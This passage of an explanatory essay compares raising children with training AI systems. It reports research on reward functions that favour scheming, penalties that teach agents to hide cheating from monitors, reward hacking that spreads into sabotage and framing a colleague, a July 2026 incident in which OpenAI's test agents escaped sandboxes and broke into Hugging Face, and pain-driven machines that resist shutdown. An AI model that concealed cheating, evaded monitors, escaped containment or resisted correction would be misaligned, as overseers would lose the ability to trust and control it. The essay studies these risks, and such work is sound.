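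Existing studies of families don't settle the question. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (2022) describes research on parenting and children's cheating as inconsistent. Students who had experienced harsh discipline cheated more, but a later study of preschoolers found no link between cheating and their parents' behavior. *From vulnerability to duplicity* (2025) found that people who had been maltreated as children reported lying more often. These findings don't show how many of the children's thefts or lies their parents noticed. Even if children who escaped punishment did become less honest, Alexander could explain it by what they had learned, and Yudkowsky could explain it by his spoiled aristocrat.

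Whether a machine learns the rule or learns not to be caught depends largely on whether it stops experimenting. In the stove calculation, the probability of touching the stove fell below 1% but never reached zero. Over R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, a system that stole 1% of the time would steal 53,000 times, giving it many chances to discover which thefts go unnoticed. If it stole once in a million attempts, it would steal only about five times and might never find out. Researchers could train a system from scratch with every theft detected, then stop detecting thefts and see whether it starts stealing again. If it didn't, Alexander's mechanism would work without human instincts.

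### Rewards based on visible behaviour

Byrnes expects machines to learn not to get caught. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what a system visibly does and on the state of the world. The term covers almost every reward function in use, from points in a video game to human ratings of a chatbot's answers.

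Under such a function, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. A system that breaks the rules only when it is safe to do so gets at least as much reward as one that always follows them, and sometimes more. Byrnes argues that training will therefore gradually move the system's motives towards breaking the rules when it is safe. He expects the system to end up scheming, which means pretending to be cooperative while looking for chances to escape control. For example, it might secretly copy itself onto the internet and have the copy gather money and power. Such a copy would be useful for almost anything the system had learned to want, so the argument doesn't require the system to want reward for its own sake.

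Developers could set traps, giving the system fake opportunities to break the rules and penalising it when it takes them. Byrnes thinks this would teach it to recognise traps. A prisoner caught and punished after several escape attempts still wants to escape, and he will go if a riot leaves the gate open and the guards dead. The example shows that punishment often fails to remove a desire, but the prisoner wanted to be free before his first attempt. A system early in training may not have the desire yet, and Alexander's story is about that stage.

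Another objection is that "never steal" is simpler than a rule with an exception, so a learner should prefer it. Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions. In *Pac-Man*, for example, they learn that ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue. In his view, simplicity can decide between two rules only when no evidence separates them, and a system that has benefited from secretly breaking rules has such evidence. The quality of detection in early training therefore matters, because if every violation were caught, the evidence would fit both rules equally well.

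Developers could use AI assistants to monitor the system they are training, and Byrnes grants that this might stop it from going very far wrong. But no monitor is perfect, and he thinks the system would still want to break the rules when it could. He compares the system to a small boy who wants to fly a rocket, because it is easy to stop the boy from taking one but hard to stop him from wanting to fly it.

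A commenter on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* replied that people could start with a human overseer, who isn't scheming, and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to what he had written and revised the essay, though he rejects the plan for other reasons. The commenter's reply is probably the best one to his argument because it doesn't require any single monitor to be perfect forever, though each assistant must be good enough to train a successor that is at least as trustworthy.

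The most obvious objection is that chatbots already trained on human ratings don't seem to be planning to seize power. Byrnes attributes this mainly to the weakness of that training, since most of a chatbot's abilities come from pretraining. He is more worried about heavy reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which has already produced models that lie and cheat. Their lies are often easy to spot, and he expects developers to train those away. His prediction is therefore hard to test on current models, because neither good behaviour nor easily spotted lies count against it.

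People show that a learner can care about harms that nobody will discover. Byrnes imagines being offered a bubble tea for his wife if he secretly destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse because his innate social drives make the thought of their deaths unpleasant, even when nobody is watching.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple model to work out when a penalty makes an AI agent honest and when it makes the agent hide its cheating. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each task it appears to complete. It can work honestly, cheat openly, or cheat and spend effort concealing it. Some tasks are impossible to complete honestly. The penalty is the loss of the reward for any cheating that a monitor detects.

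Suppose honest work on a solvable task takes 0.1 units of effort, cheating takes 0.01, and hiding the cheating takes another 0.04. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 20% of hidden cheating.

| What the agent does | Average payoff before the penalty | With the penalty | If cheating never earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Honest work on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
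| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Before developers add the penalty, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. Afterwards, honest work earns the most on solvable tasks, as the developers intended, but hidden cheating earns the most on impossible ones. The monitor now detects much less cheating, so the developers may think they have solved the problem.

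An agent often can't tell whether a task is possible. If it thinks the task has a probability w of being impossible, the average reward it expects from honest work is (1 − w) × 0.9. Once w is above about 0.17, this is less than the 0.75 it expects from hidden cheating, so the agent will also hide cheating on many tasks it could have done honestly. Impossible-looking tasks also played a part in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

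To make hidden cheating on impossible tasks unprofitable, the monitor would have to detect more than 95% of it. The developers could also add a fine, but it would have to be more than 3.75 times the reward. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of honest attempts, the fine would have to be more than 7.5 times the reward, because honest agents would sometimes be fined too. If the monitor flagged honest attempts as often as hidden cheating, no fine would be large enough.

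Hochberg prefers to fix the flaw that lets cheating earn a reward. Developers can also reward an agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. In this example that reward would have to exceed 0.75, which would give the agent an incentive to give up on hard tasks, so the developers would need to check some of its reports. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network that handled every kind of task, rewards for honest reports worked in nearly all runs when they were in place from the start, but often failed to displace hidden cheating by the end of training when they were introduced with the penalty.

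Hochberg notes that OpenAI avoids some of this pressure by leaving the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training attempt. Children are likewise more likely to keep writing honestly in a diary if their parents read it but never punish them for anything in it.

Hochberg also describes experiments in which selection produced concealment. Charles Ofria studied self-copying computer programs and deleted any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise his test and stop copying during it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its written reasoning.

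Penalties don't always have this effect. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs in which coding models were rewarded for passing a visible test while the researchers held back other tests. The models were penalised when a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, detected signs of deception. A much higher pass rate on the visible test than on all the tests suggests that a model was exploiting the visible test, though it doesn't prove that the model did so deliberately.

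| Strength of the penalty | Runs with a gap of more than 30 percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 |
| 1 | 46 of 86 |
| 3 | 31 of 90 |
| 10 | 13 of 90 |

Large gaps were less common with stronger penalties, but the probe did not reliably show which models had improved. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with a low deception score, and 75 of those still had a gap of more than 10 points. The same probe, run on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's answers, detected 42 of those 75.

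### Cheating that spreads

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also learn something about how to behave elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this possibility. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or in invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it on programming tasks where those methods worked, taken from Claude's own training.

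The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), such models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. Hochberg reports that when researchers asked the model in the main experiment to write a program for detecting specification gaming, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials. After standard safety training, the model behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

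Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had seen it earlier in 2025, when they trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws and its replies in unrelated conversations began to include claims that AI should enslave humans. One explanation is that the model generalises from "I am doing something bad" to "I am bad".

Anthropic's researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model in its prompt during training that the shortcuts were acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Similarly, a child who is told to help themselves to biscuits may eat as many as a thief would, but doesn't learn to steal. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training.

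This result matters for the choice between the two rules because the model could earn the same reward for the same shortcut with or without permission. The reward alone therefore did not determine what the model learned about behaving elsewhere.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies have found that models easily learn to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appears less reliably. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one of the most misaligned runs, the model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials when doing so would expand its own role, but gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions only 2.5% of the time.

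Permission had no clear benefit in their experiments. In two of the tests, misbehaviour was highest with prompts that allowed or encouraged cheating, though they trained only one model with each prompt. They also added short statements to the prompts of a model that often misbehaved. Statements that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than instructions to act ethically did, as one would expect if it had learned not to get caught. But they tested only two models this way, and the statements about evaluation slightly increased misbehaviour in the better-behaved one.

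Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large open models on a wide variety of programming tasks that allowed cheating, without telling the models how to cheat. Both models cheated often, and one regularly wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, but neither showed a clear increase in wider misbehaviour. The researchers then tested one model with a prompt saying that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. It cheated less for a short time and then returned to its old rate, still without misbehaving more widely.

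Yudelson and Ivanov think their models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. If so, the models had learned something like "try this when there is a test to pass", rather than "never cheat" or "never get caught". The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. They may have avoided broad misalignment when they learned the tricks because they had read no documents beforehand presenting specification gaming as a single, named trait, which a model might associate with a malicious character.

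The published results may also overstate how often cheating leads to wider misbehaviour. A commenter on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* wrote that several earlier attempts to produce wider misbehaviour with this kind of training had failed and were never published.

### Permission in advance

Jose and Stastny reproduced both of Anthropic's main findings using a version of Meta's Llama model. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

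They then asked whether developers could give the permission earlier, so that it would still protect a model when someone else trained it later. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented specification gaming as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of specification gaming, defended this view when challenged, and rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

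None of this protected the model. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received neither the documents nor permission. The model could explain why cheating was harmless, but the explanation did not determine what it learned from cheating.

In another case, when invented documents linked specification gaming with judging actions by their consequences, models that later learned to cheat also began to reason about ethics that way. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association is easier than breaking the one between cheating and bad character that a model picks up in pretraining. They used only one model, and far less text than a developer would use to train a model's values.

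*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with a different form of preparation. Its most effective set of training text kept misalignment near the minimum in every run under ordinary prompts, whereas giving permission in the prompt failed in at least one run. The content of the text mattered, because three sets on unrelated subjects did not work. But the prepared models still misbehaved under the kind of prompt that the preparation had set aside for bad behaviour.

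Misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts is easy to miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on written examples of bad behaviour and found that giving them permission for it could still leave them with this kind of misbehaviour. The models seemed safe in ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original permission, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when a model had learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning.

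Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

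## Hazards that cannot be learned by trial and error

A child can learn from a hot stove because the burn heals and an adult is usually near. The adult can cool the burn and, on another day, show the child that a stove is harmless when switched off. A child with no adult around may draw too strong a lesson from one injury and never correct it. If the injury doesn't heal, the lesson comes too late to help.

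### Learning too much from one injury

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001) studied this kind of bias, called the hot stove effect, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners who repeat whatever has worked will drop options that happen to look bad at first, so they never find out that some of those options are good. This biases them especially against risky and unfamiliar options.

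Suppose a learner can choose a safe option that always gives a reward of 0 or a risky one that gives +3 or −1 with equal chance. The risky option is better because its average reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. The learner tries the risky option once, then keeps choosing it unless its average reward so far falls below 0.

Half the learners get −1 the first time they try the risky option. They switch to the safe option and learn nothing more about the risky one, so they go on believing that it pays −1. The other half get +3 first and are too optimistic, but they keep choosing the risky option and their average falls towards 1. A few of them later have such a bad run that they switch too. Eventually, about 54% of learners give up the better option, even though they all recorded the payoffs correctly.

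Reduced exposure is enough to cause the bias, even without complete avoidance. A child frightened by a dog will still meet dogs, but fewer of them. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs vary around a true average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average is −0.14 instead of 0, and 59% of learners end up below 0. This happens because ten more payoffs will typically dilute a first average of +1 to 2/12, or about 0.17, while a single further payoff will typically dilute a first average of −1 only to −2/3.

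Learners who follow Bayes' rule, and so allow for how small their samples are, make no error on average. But in the standard case that Denrell analyses, most of them still underestimate the option, and a minority overestimate it by a larger amount. The bias in the simple averages disappears with enough further experience, but a learner who has stopped trying the option won't get that experience.

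Denrell's website *Hot Stove Effect* lists evidence from outside the laboratory. Amy Dittmar and Ran Duchin found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the theory, although cautious firms may also prefer to hire such executives. Other research applies the idea to trust. Someone who wrongly believes that strangers will cheat avoids dealing with them, and so never meets the honest ones.

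Other people can correct the bias by bringing someone back to what they have been avoiding. A boss assigns a task an employee would have refused, or a friend insists on another visit to a restaurant. A parent does much the same for a burned child by resting a hand on the cold stove.

Without such help, a learner can wait longer before judging. In the example with +3 and −1, a learner who tries the risky option four times before deciding will reject it only after four losses in a row, which happens to 1 learner in 16. Denrell and March point out that slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. Four tries do little harm when each loss is only 1, but they do too much harm when the risky option is touching a hotplate.

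Children seem to be more willing than adults to risk losses to gain information. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a task in which avoiding losses led people to wrong conclusions. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults did and learned more about how the task worked, though exploring could lead to greater losses. Gopnik's *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* suggests that this can be worthwhile because other people provide food and protection during a long childhood, which leaves a child free to try things that bring no reward.

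Machines can make the same mistake. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) analyses a "greedy" program that always picks the option with the best average so far, and notes that it can get stuck on a worse one. A program that allows for uncertainty, by treating a rarely tried option as possibly much better than its average, underestimates its options less. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) had language models choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. In many runs of most experiments, the model never picked the best option again after a few early rounds.

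Training can make this worse. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on such choices permanently stopped choosing the best option more often than the pretrained model did. In a run of 300 rounds, a trained model chose the best option either almost always or almost never, much like the lucky and unlucky learners in the example.

### How many safe trials are enough

A learner can overcome the hot stove effect by trying again, but only if it and everyone nearby can survive the next mistake. Developers need to know that severe accidents are rare before they let a system act freely, and a long record without accidents provides less assurance than it seems to.

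Suppose a kitchen robot has a probability p of spilling boiling water on someone each time it carries a pan. The chance of n trips without a spill is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that spills are rarer than p, the developers need enough trips that a robot with a spill rate of p would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

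| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure | Time at ten minutes per trial, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 57 years |

If one spill occurs during the test, the number of trips needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 rises from about 30,000 to about 47,000. Even that rate may be much too high, because 100,000 robots each carrying 100 pans a day would have 1,000 spills a day.

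The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk as real use. Thirty thousand trips around careful adults are weak evidence that a robot is safe in a kitchen with a toddler, and no responsible developer would run that many trials with a real toddler. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of trials.

### Learning without the accident

Engineers have developed several ways for a system to learn about a hazard without causing an accident. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) divides them into methods that change the system's goal and methods that change how it explores.

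One way to change the aim is to count harm separately from reward and set a limit on it. The system then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping expected harm within the limit. Eitan Altman set out the mathematics in a 1999 book, and in 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues adapted the approach to neural networks.

Suppose the robot earns 10 per shift by taking a short route past the cooker, but a bystander gets burned on 5% of those shifts. A long route earns 6 and burns nobody. If the developers use an ordinary penalty for each burn, they have to guess its size. The short route is better if the penalty is below 80, and the long route is better if it is above 80, since 10 − 0.05 × 80 = 6. If they instead set a limit of one burn per 100 shifts, the best policy takes the short route on a fifth of shifts and earns an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 per shift.

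The limit applies to an average, so this robot will still burn someone about once in 100 shifts. Other methods focus on the worst outcomes. Suppose one action always causes a loss of 1, while another causes no loss 99% of the time and a loss of 50 the rest. The second has a lower average loss, 0.5, but its average across the worst 5% of outcomes is 10, so a system that minimises that figure will choose the first. If the system has never encountered the loss of 50 and its designers didn't think of it, however, it will estimate the second action's loss as zero and choose that instead.

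Mahajan and Seymour describe recent theoretical work showing that stricter limits on harm slow down the learning of rewards, with a similar trade-off for systems that avoid risk. Such limits also require a harm that someone can measure, and burns are much easier to measure than a user's gradual loss of judgement.

In simulation, a machine can have accidents without hurting anyone. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block by giving it about a hundred years of simulated practice. The developers varied the simulated friction, weights and other properties so that the real hand would be just one more variation. By 2025, neural networks such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could generate simulated surroundings from a written description. But a simulator contains only the hazards that come from its designers or its data. A robot that practises in a simulated kitchen where hot surfaces always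 glow will be badly prepared for an induction hob. For language models that work as agents, developers use a "sandbox", an isolated computer where the model can run programs without affecting anything outside it.

Developers can also have a person supervise the learner, like an adult watching a child near a stove. In 2017 William Saunders and colleagues had a person block every catastrophic move while a program learned Atari games. After about four hours, a second program trained to imitate the person's decisions took over. It prevented all the catastrophes that were simple to recognise, but only some of the more complex ones.

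A human can't watch everything a modern system does. Spending five seconds on each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would take more than 7,000 hours. Developers now give much of this work to other AI models, which review an agent's actions or read its written reasoning and alert a person if something looks dangerous.

### Fear as a guard

A learner can also have a built-in safeguard. Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed one in 2016, after noticing that game-playing programs kept repeating disasters they had learned to avoid. Once a program avoided a disaster, it stopped seeing examples of it and forgot the danger. The researchers trained a separate network to recognise the moments before a catastrophe. The network's estimate of the danger counted against any action that led to such a moment, so the program could stay cautious without new accidents. But the network needed some catastrophes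 to learn from, which is acceptable only in a game.

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) models fear as a safeguard that is strong at first and then weakens. One part of the simulated agent learns which actions bring the most reward, counting pain as negative reward. Another part learns only how much pain to expect in each place and pushes the agent to withdraw. Because this second part ignores rewards, later rewards can't cancel out what it has learned about pain.

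A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the fear counts:

weight = 6.5 × average size of recent prediction errors, up to a maximum of 1

If the agent's predictions have recently been wrong by 0.1 on average, the weight is 0.65, and it drops to 0.13 when the average error falls to 0.02. The agent is therefore cautious in unfamiliar surroundings and bolder once it can predict what will happen.

The researchers compared this agent with others whose fear had a fixed weight, in a small simulated world with painful squares and a rewarding goal. Raising the fixed weight to 0.5 reduced the total pain during learning, but the agent took longer to reach the goal. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it avoided pain so strongly that it struggled to find the goal. The agent with flexible fear was almost as safe as the one at 0.5 and considerably faster.

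A second simulation produced something close to the hot stove effect. A maze had a small reward on one side and a reward ten times as large on the other, behind a painful stretch. The larger reward was still slightly better after subtracting the pain. Agents with a strong fixed fear visited the larger reward's side less often and learned less about how good it was.

To test whether people's fear is flexible, the researchers had 28 volunteers in virtual reality either touch a jellyfish or draw back from it, with real pain for a wrong choice. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the volunteers' choices made no difference in the first half, and the pain came half the time. In the second half, the right choice avoided it 80% of the time. A model with flexible fear fitted both the choices and the reaction times well. The researchers present this as a basic test of the idea, and one task with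 28 people can't be more than that.

This guard works much better for frequent small pains than for rare disasters. A robot that has crossed a kitchen 5,000 times without an accident makes small prediction errors, so its fear fades. By the rule of three, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700.

### When the first failure is final

All these methods assume that someone can still correct the system after something goes wrong. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this assumption fails for existential risks, meaning disasters that would destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to deal with dangerous animals, poisonous food and car accidents because such disasters happened repeatedly and the survivors changed their habits and laws. Nobody can learn this way from a disaster that leaves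 no survivors or no chance of recovery. Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee such disasters and pay to prevent them.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 essay that AI developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. He thought researchers could probably solve alignment if they had decades and unlimited retries, as they have had with most hard problems in science.

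*What Values May an AI Learn?* calls the move from systems that can't take over to systems that can the "distributional leap". Developers can't test how the more powerful systems behave, because a failed test would leave humanity powerless. Results from weaker systems may also mislead them. A system too weak to win a conflict with its makers has a reason to cooperate whatever it wants, so even thirty thousand safe trials are weak evidence about its aims or about how a system that could win would behave.

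Parents never face this leap. A furious two-year-old can't do her parents much harm. By the time she is strong enough to, she lives among millions of adults roughly as strong and clever as she is, and police and courts can restrain her if her upbringing has failed. Gopnik is right that people have always had an alignment problem with their children, but it has usually been an easier one, because no child becomes more powerful than everyone else together. The nearest human equivalent may be the heir to an absolute monarch, whose tutors could not count on anyone to restrain their pupil later.

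An advanced AI system might have no equals of this kind. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model, but the copies have the same weights, so a flaw in one is probably present in the others. Several companies' systems of similar ability might hold one another in check, as adults do. But systems that can restrain each other can also cooperate, so it is uncertain whether they would use that restraint on behalf of people.

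### Learning from smaller failures

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's essay in 2022. He accepted that there may be a first critical try, but argued that people can still learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. Weaker systems can already deceive people or exploit a flawed reward, and researchers can use them to study why this happens and which remedies work.

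OpenAI has made a similar case for releasing systems gradually. In a 2025 statement on safety, it described AI development as a series of increasingly capable systems, with no single leap, and argued that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, the first system able to overpower people will differ only a little from one that developers have already studied.

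Developers can learn safely by trial and error only if small failures come before large ones and someone notices them and understands their cause. The developers also have to act on the lesson before the next system is much more capable. The argument for this approach is strongest when abilities grow slowly and failures are easy to see, and weakest if a system hides its failures or if a modest gain in ability greatly increases what it can get away with.

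### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested this argument. The company was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, without some of the safeguards it applies to released products. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes without internet access, but many of them found a way to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot".

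OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own response.

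Much of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into another company mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The version of the scoring program that OpenAI used didn't include the check, so the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

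Smaller failures had come first. OpenAI's technical report gives their dates.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | A team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of an internal software service | Staff traced an alert to the hacking test but let the test continue |
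| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

After the early failures, OpenAI had several weeks in which it could have prevented the break-in. Its staff saw important parts of what was happening, but the people in charge of the July response didn't understand what the message board meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

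The internal model behind most of the attack was partly trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI found that some agents had earned reward during training after probing the systems around them, and that this probing became more common as training went on. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what happened in July. Training had rewarded these episodes before anyone at the company treated them as failures.

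In other ways the incident supports the case for learning from failure. OpenAI shut the agents down and reports no effect on its customers' data. It locked away the model's weights, paused some of its training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also said it was expanding the training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task seems impossible. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround its released products made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because the company had improved its methods with knowledge of the incident.

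The copies behaved differently even though they shared the same weights. Some agents read the message board, decided that the attack was wrong and left, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But the agents that refused didn't prevent the attack, and at least one that hesitated went ahead after another agent told it to.

Gradual release, as distinct from learning from failures in general, would not have helped here. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, and the break-in happened while the company was testing what its models could do. A developer that relies on learning from small failures among its customers may have a large failure during its own testing first.

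*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a commentary on the incident, argues that little about the hack was new and asks why this one caught people's attention. METR wants the response to such incidents to depend less on how much attention they get. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it has asked AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The investigations would examine what motives led to the misbehaviour and how training produced them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

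These events show how long a well-funded developer can take to react to a problem that its own staff have seen, though they don't show what would happen with a system that OpenAI could not switch off. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, however, the staff on call knew the alarm was real. They had traced it to agents using an internal service as a message board, and they advised that the test did not need to stop.

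## Giving machines something like pain or care

Even with a temperature sensor, a kitchen robot lacks the dislike of pain that a child is born with. Several researchers have tried to build something like it into machines, or have checked whether training had already produced it.

### Damage and need signals

The simplest addition is a reflex. In 2016 Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin gave a robot arm a fingertip sensor and a control system, loosely based on human nerves, that sorted contacts into light, moderate and severe "pain". The arm drew back gently from light pain, drew back faster and further from moderate pain, and went limp in severe pain to avoid making the damage worse. Like the reflex that pulls a child's hand off the stove, this involves no learning, so it wouldn't stop the robot from touching the same hotplate again.

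A robot may need two signals, one to teach it to avoid damage and another to help it recover. *Phasic and tonic pain serve distinct functions during adaptive behaviour* describes two experiments in which people gathered virtual pineapples for points. The experiments tested whether brief pain works as a punishment that people learn to avoid, and whether lasting pain makes people move less vigorously, which saves energy for recovery. A robot could receive a brief penalty when its elbow hits a cupboard, then a lasting signal that keeps the elbow slow until someone repairs it.

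In 2017 Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour proposed separate channels for reward and punishment. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two together, so a burn and a missed biscuit can have the same effect. Many methods estimate an action's value by assuming that every later choice will be the best one. Elfwing and Seymour's algorithm, MaxPain, keeps a second estimate of how much pain would follow if every later choice were the worst one, and weighs the two estimates against each other.

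Suppose a robot can take two routes to the table. The first gives a reward of 5 but passes the hotplate, where a single wrong movement would cause 10 units of pain. The second gives a reward of 4 and passes nothing hot. An ordinary learner prefers the first route because it calculates the route's value as if it will not make the wrong movement. If reward is weighted at 90% and pain at 10%, the first route scores 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 and the second scores 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot takes the second.

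In Elfwing and Seymour's simulations, the separate estimate made early learning much safer. But the designer has to choose the weights. If reward gets 95% of the weight, the robot goes past the hotplate again, and if reward gets too little, the robot may never cook anything. The pain also reflects only harm to the robot, so a toddler's burn doesn't count unless someone adds it.

A need differs from a penalty because the strength of a need depends on the body's condition. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed a model in which reward is the amount by which an event brings the body closer to its ideal state. Suppose a robot's ideal battery level is 80%. If the battery is at 30%, a charge of 20 points takes it from 50 points below the ideal to 30 below, for a reward of 20. If the battery is at 75%, the same charge takes it from 5 points below the ideal to 15 above, for a reward of −10.

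Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio took this idea further in 2019 by proposing robots made of soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, so that each machine would have to keep itself intact to go on working. Damasio thinks that feelings are the mind's view of how well a body is keeping itself alive. Man and Damasio argued that a machine with similar needs might develop an equivalent of feelings, and so have its own reason to care about what it does.

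Such a machine may resist correction. An engineer who removes the robot's battery takes its energy as far from the ideal level as possible, so a robot that plans well has a reason to avoid engineers. Many alignment researchers expect AI systems to protect themselves as a means to almost any goal, and Man and Damasio would make self-protection a goal in itself. Designers could add a rule that an authorised shutdown doesn't count as a departure from the ideal level, but the machine's good behaviour would then depend on the kind of rule that its own needs were supposed to replace.

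Supporters reply that a machine can't understand loss if it has nothing to lose. Man and Damasio suggested two rules for a well-behaved robot: feel good and feel empathy. The roboticist Minoru Asada has argued that a robot with artificial pain could come to share the pain of others and develop a kind of morality from it.

Byrnes's account of human sympathy partly supports the idea that vulnerability produces empathy. It starts from the child's own bad experiences, but it also requires a circuit that responds to other people's distress. Vulnerability may be necessary for human-like empathy, but it isn't sufficient. It is much closer to being sufficient for self-protection, so designers who add only vulnerability are likely to get the danger of a self-protective machine without the benefit of empathy.

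### A pain direction in language models

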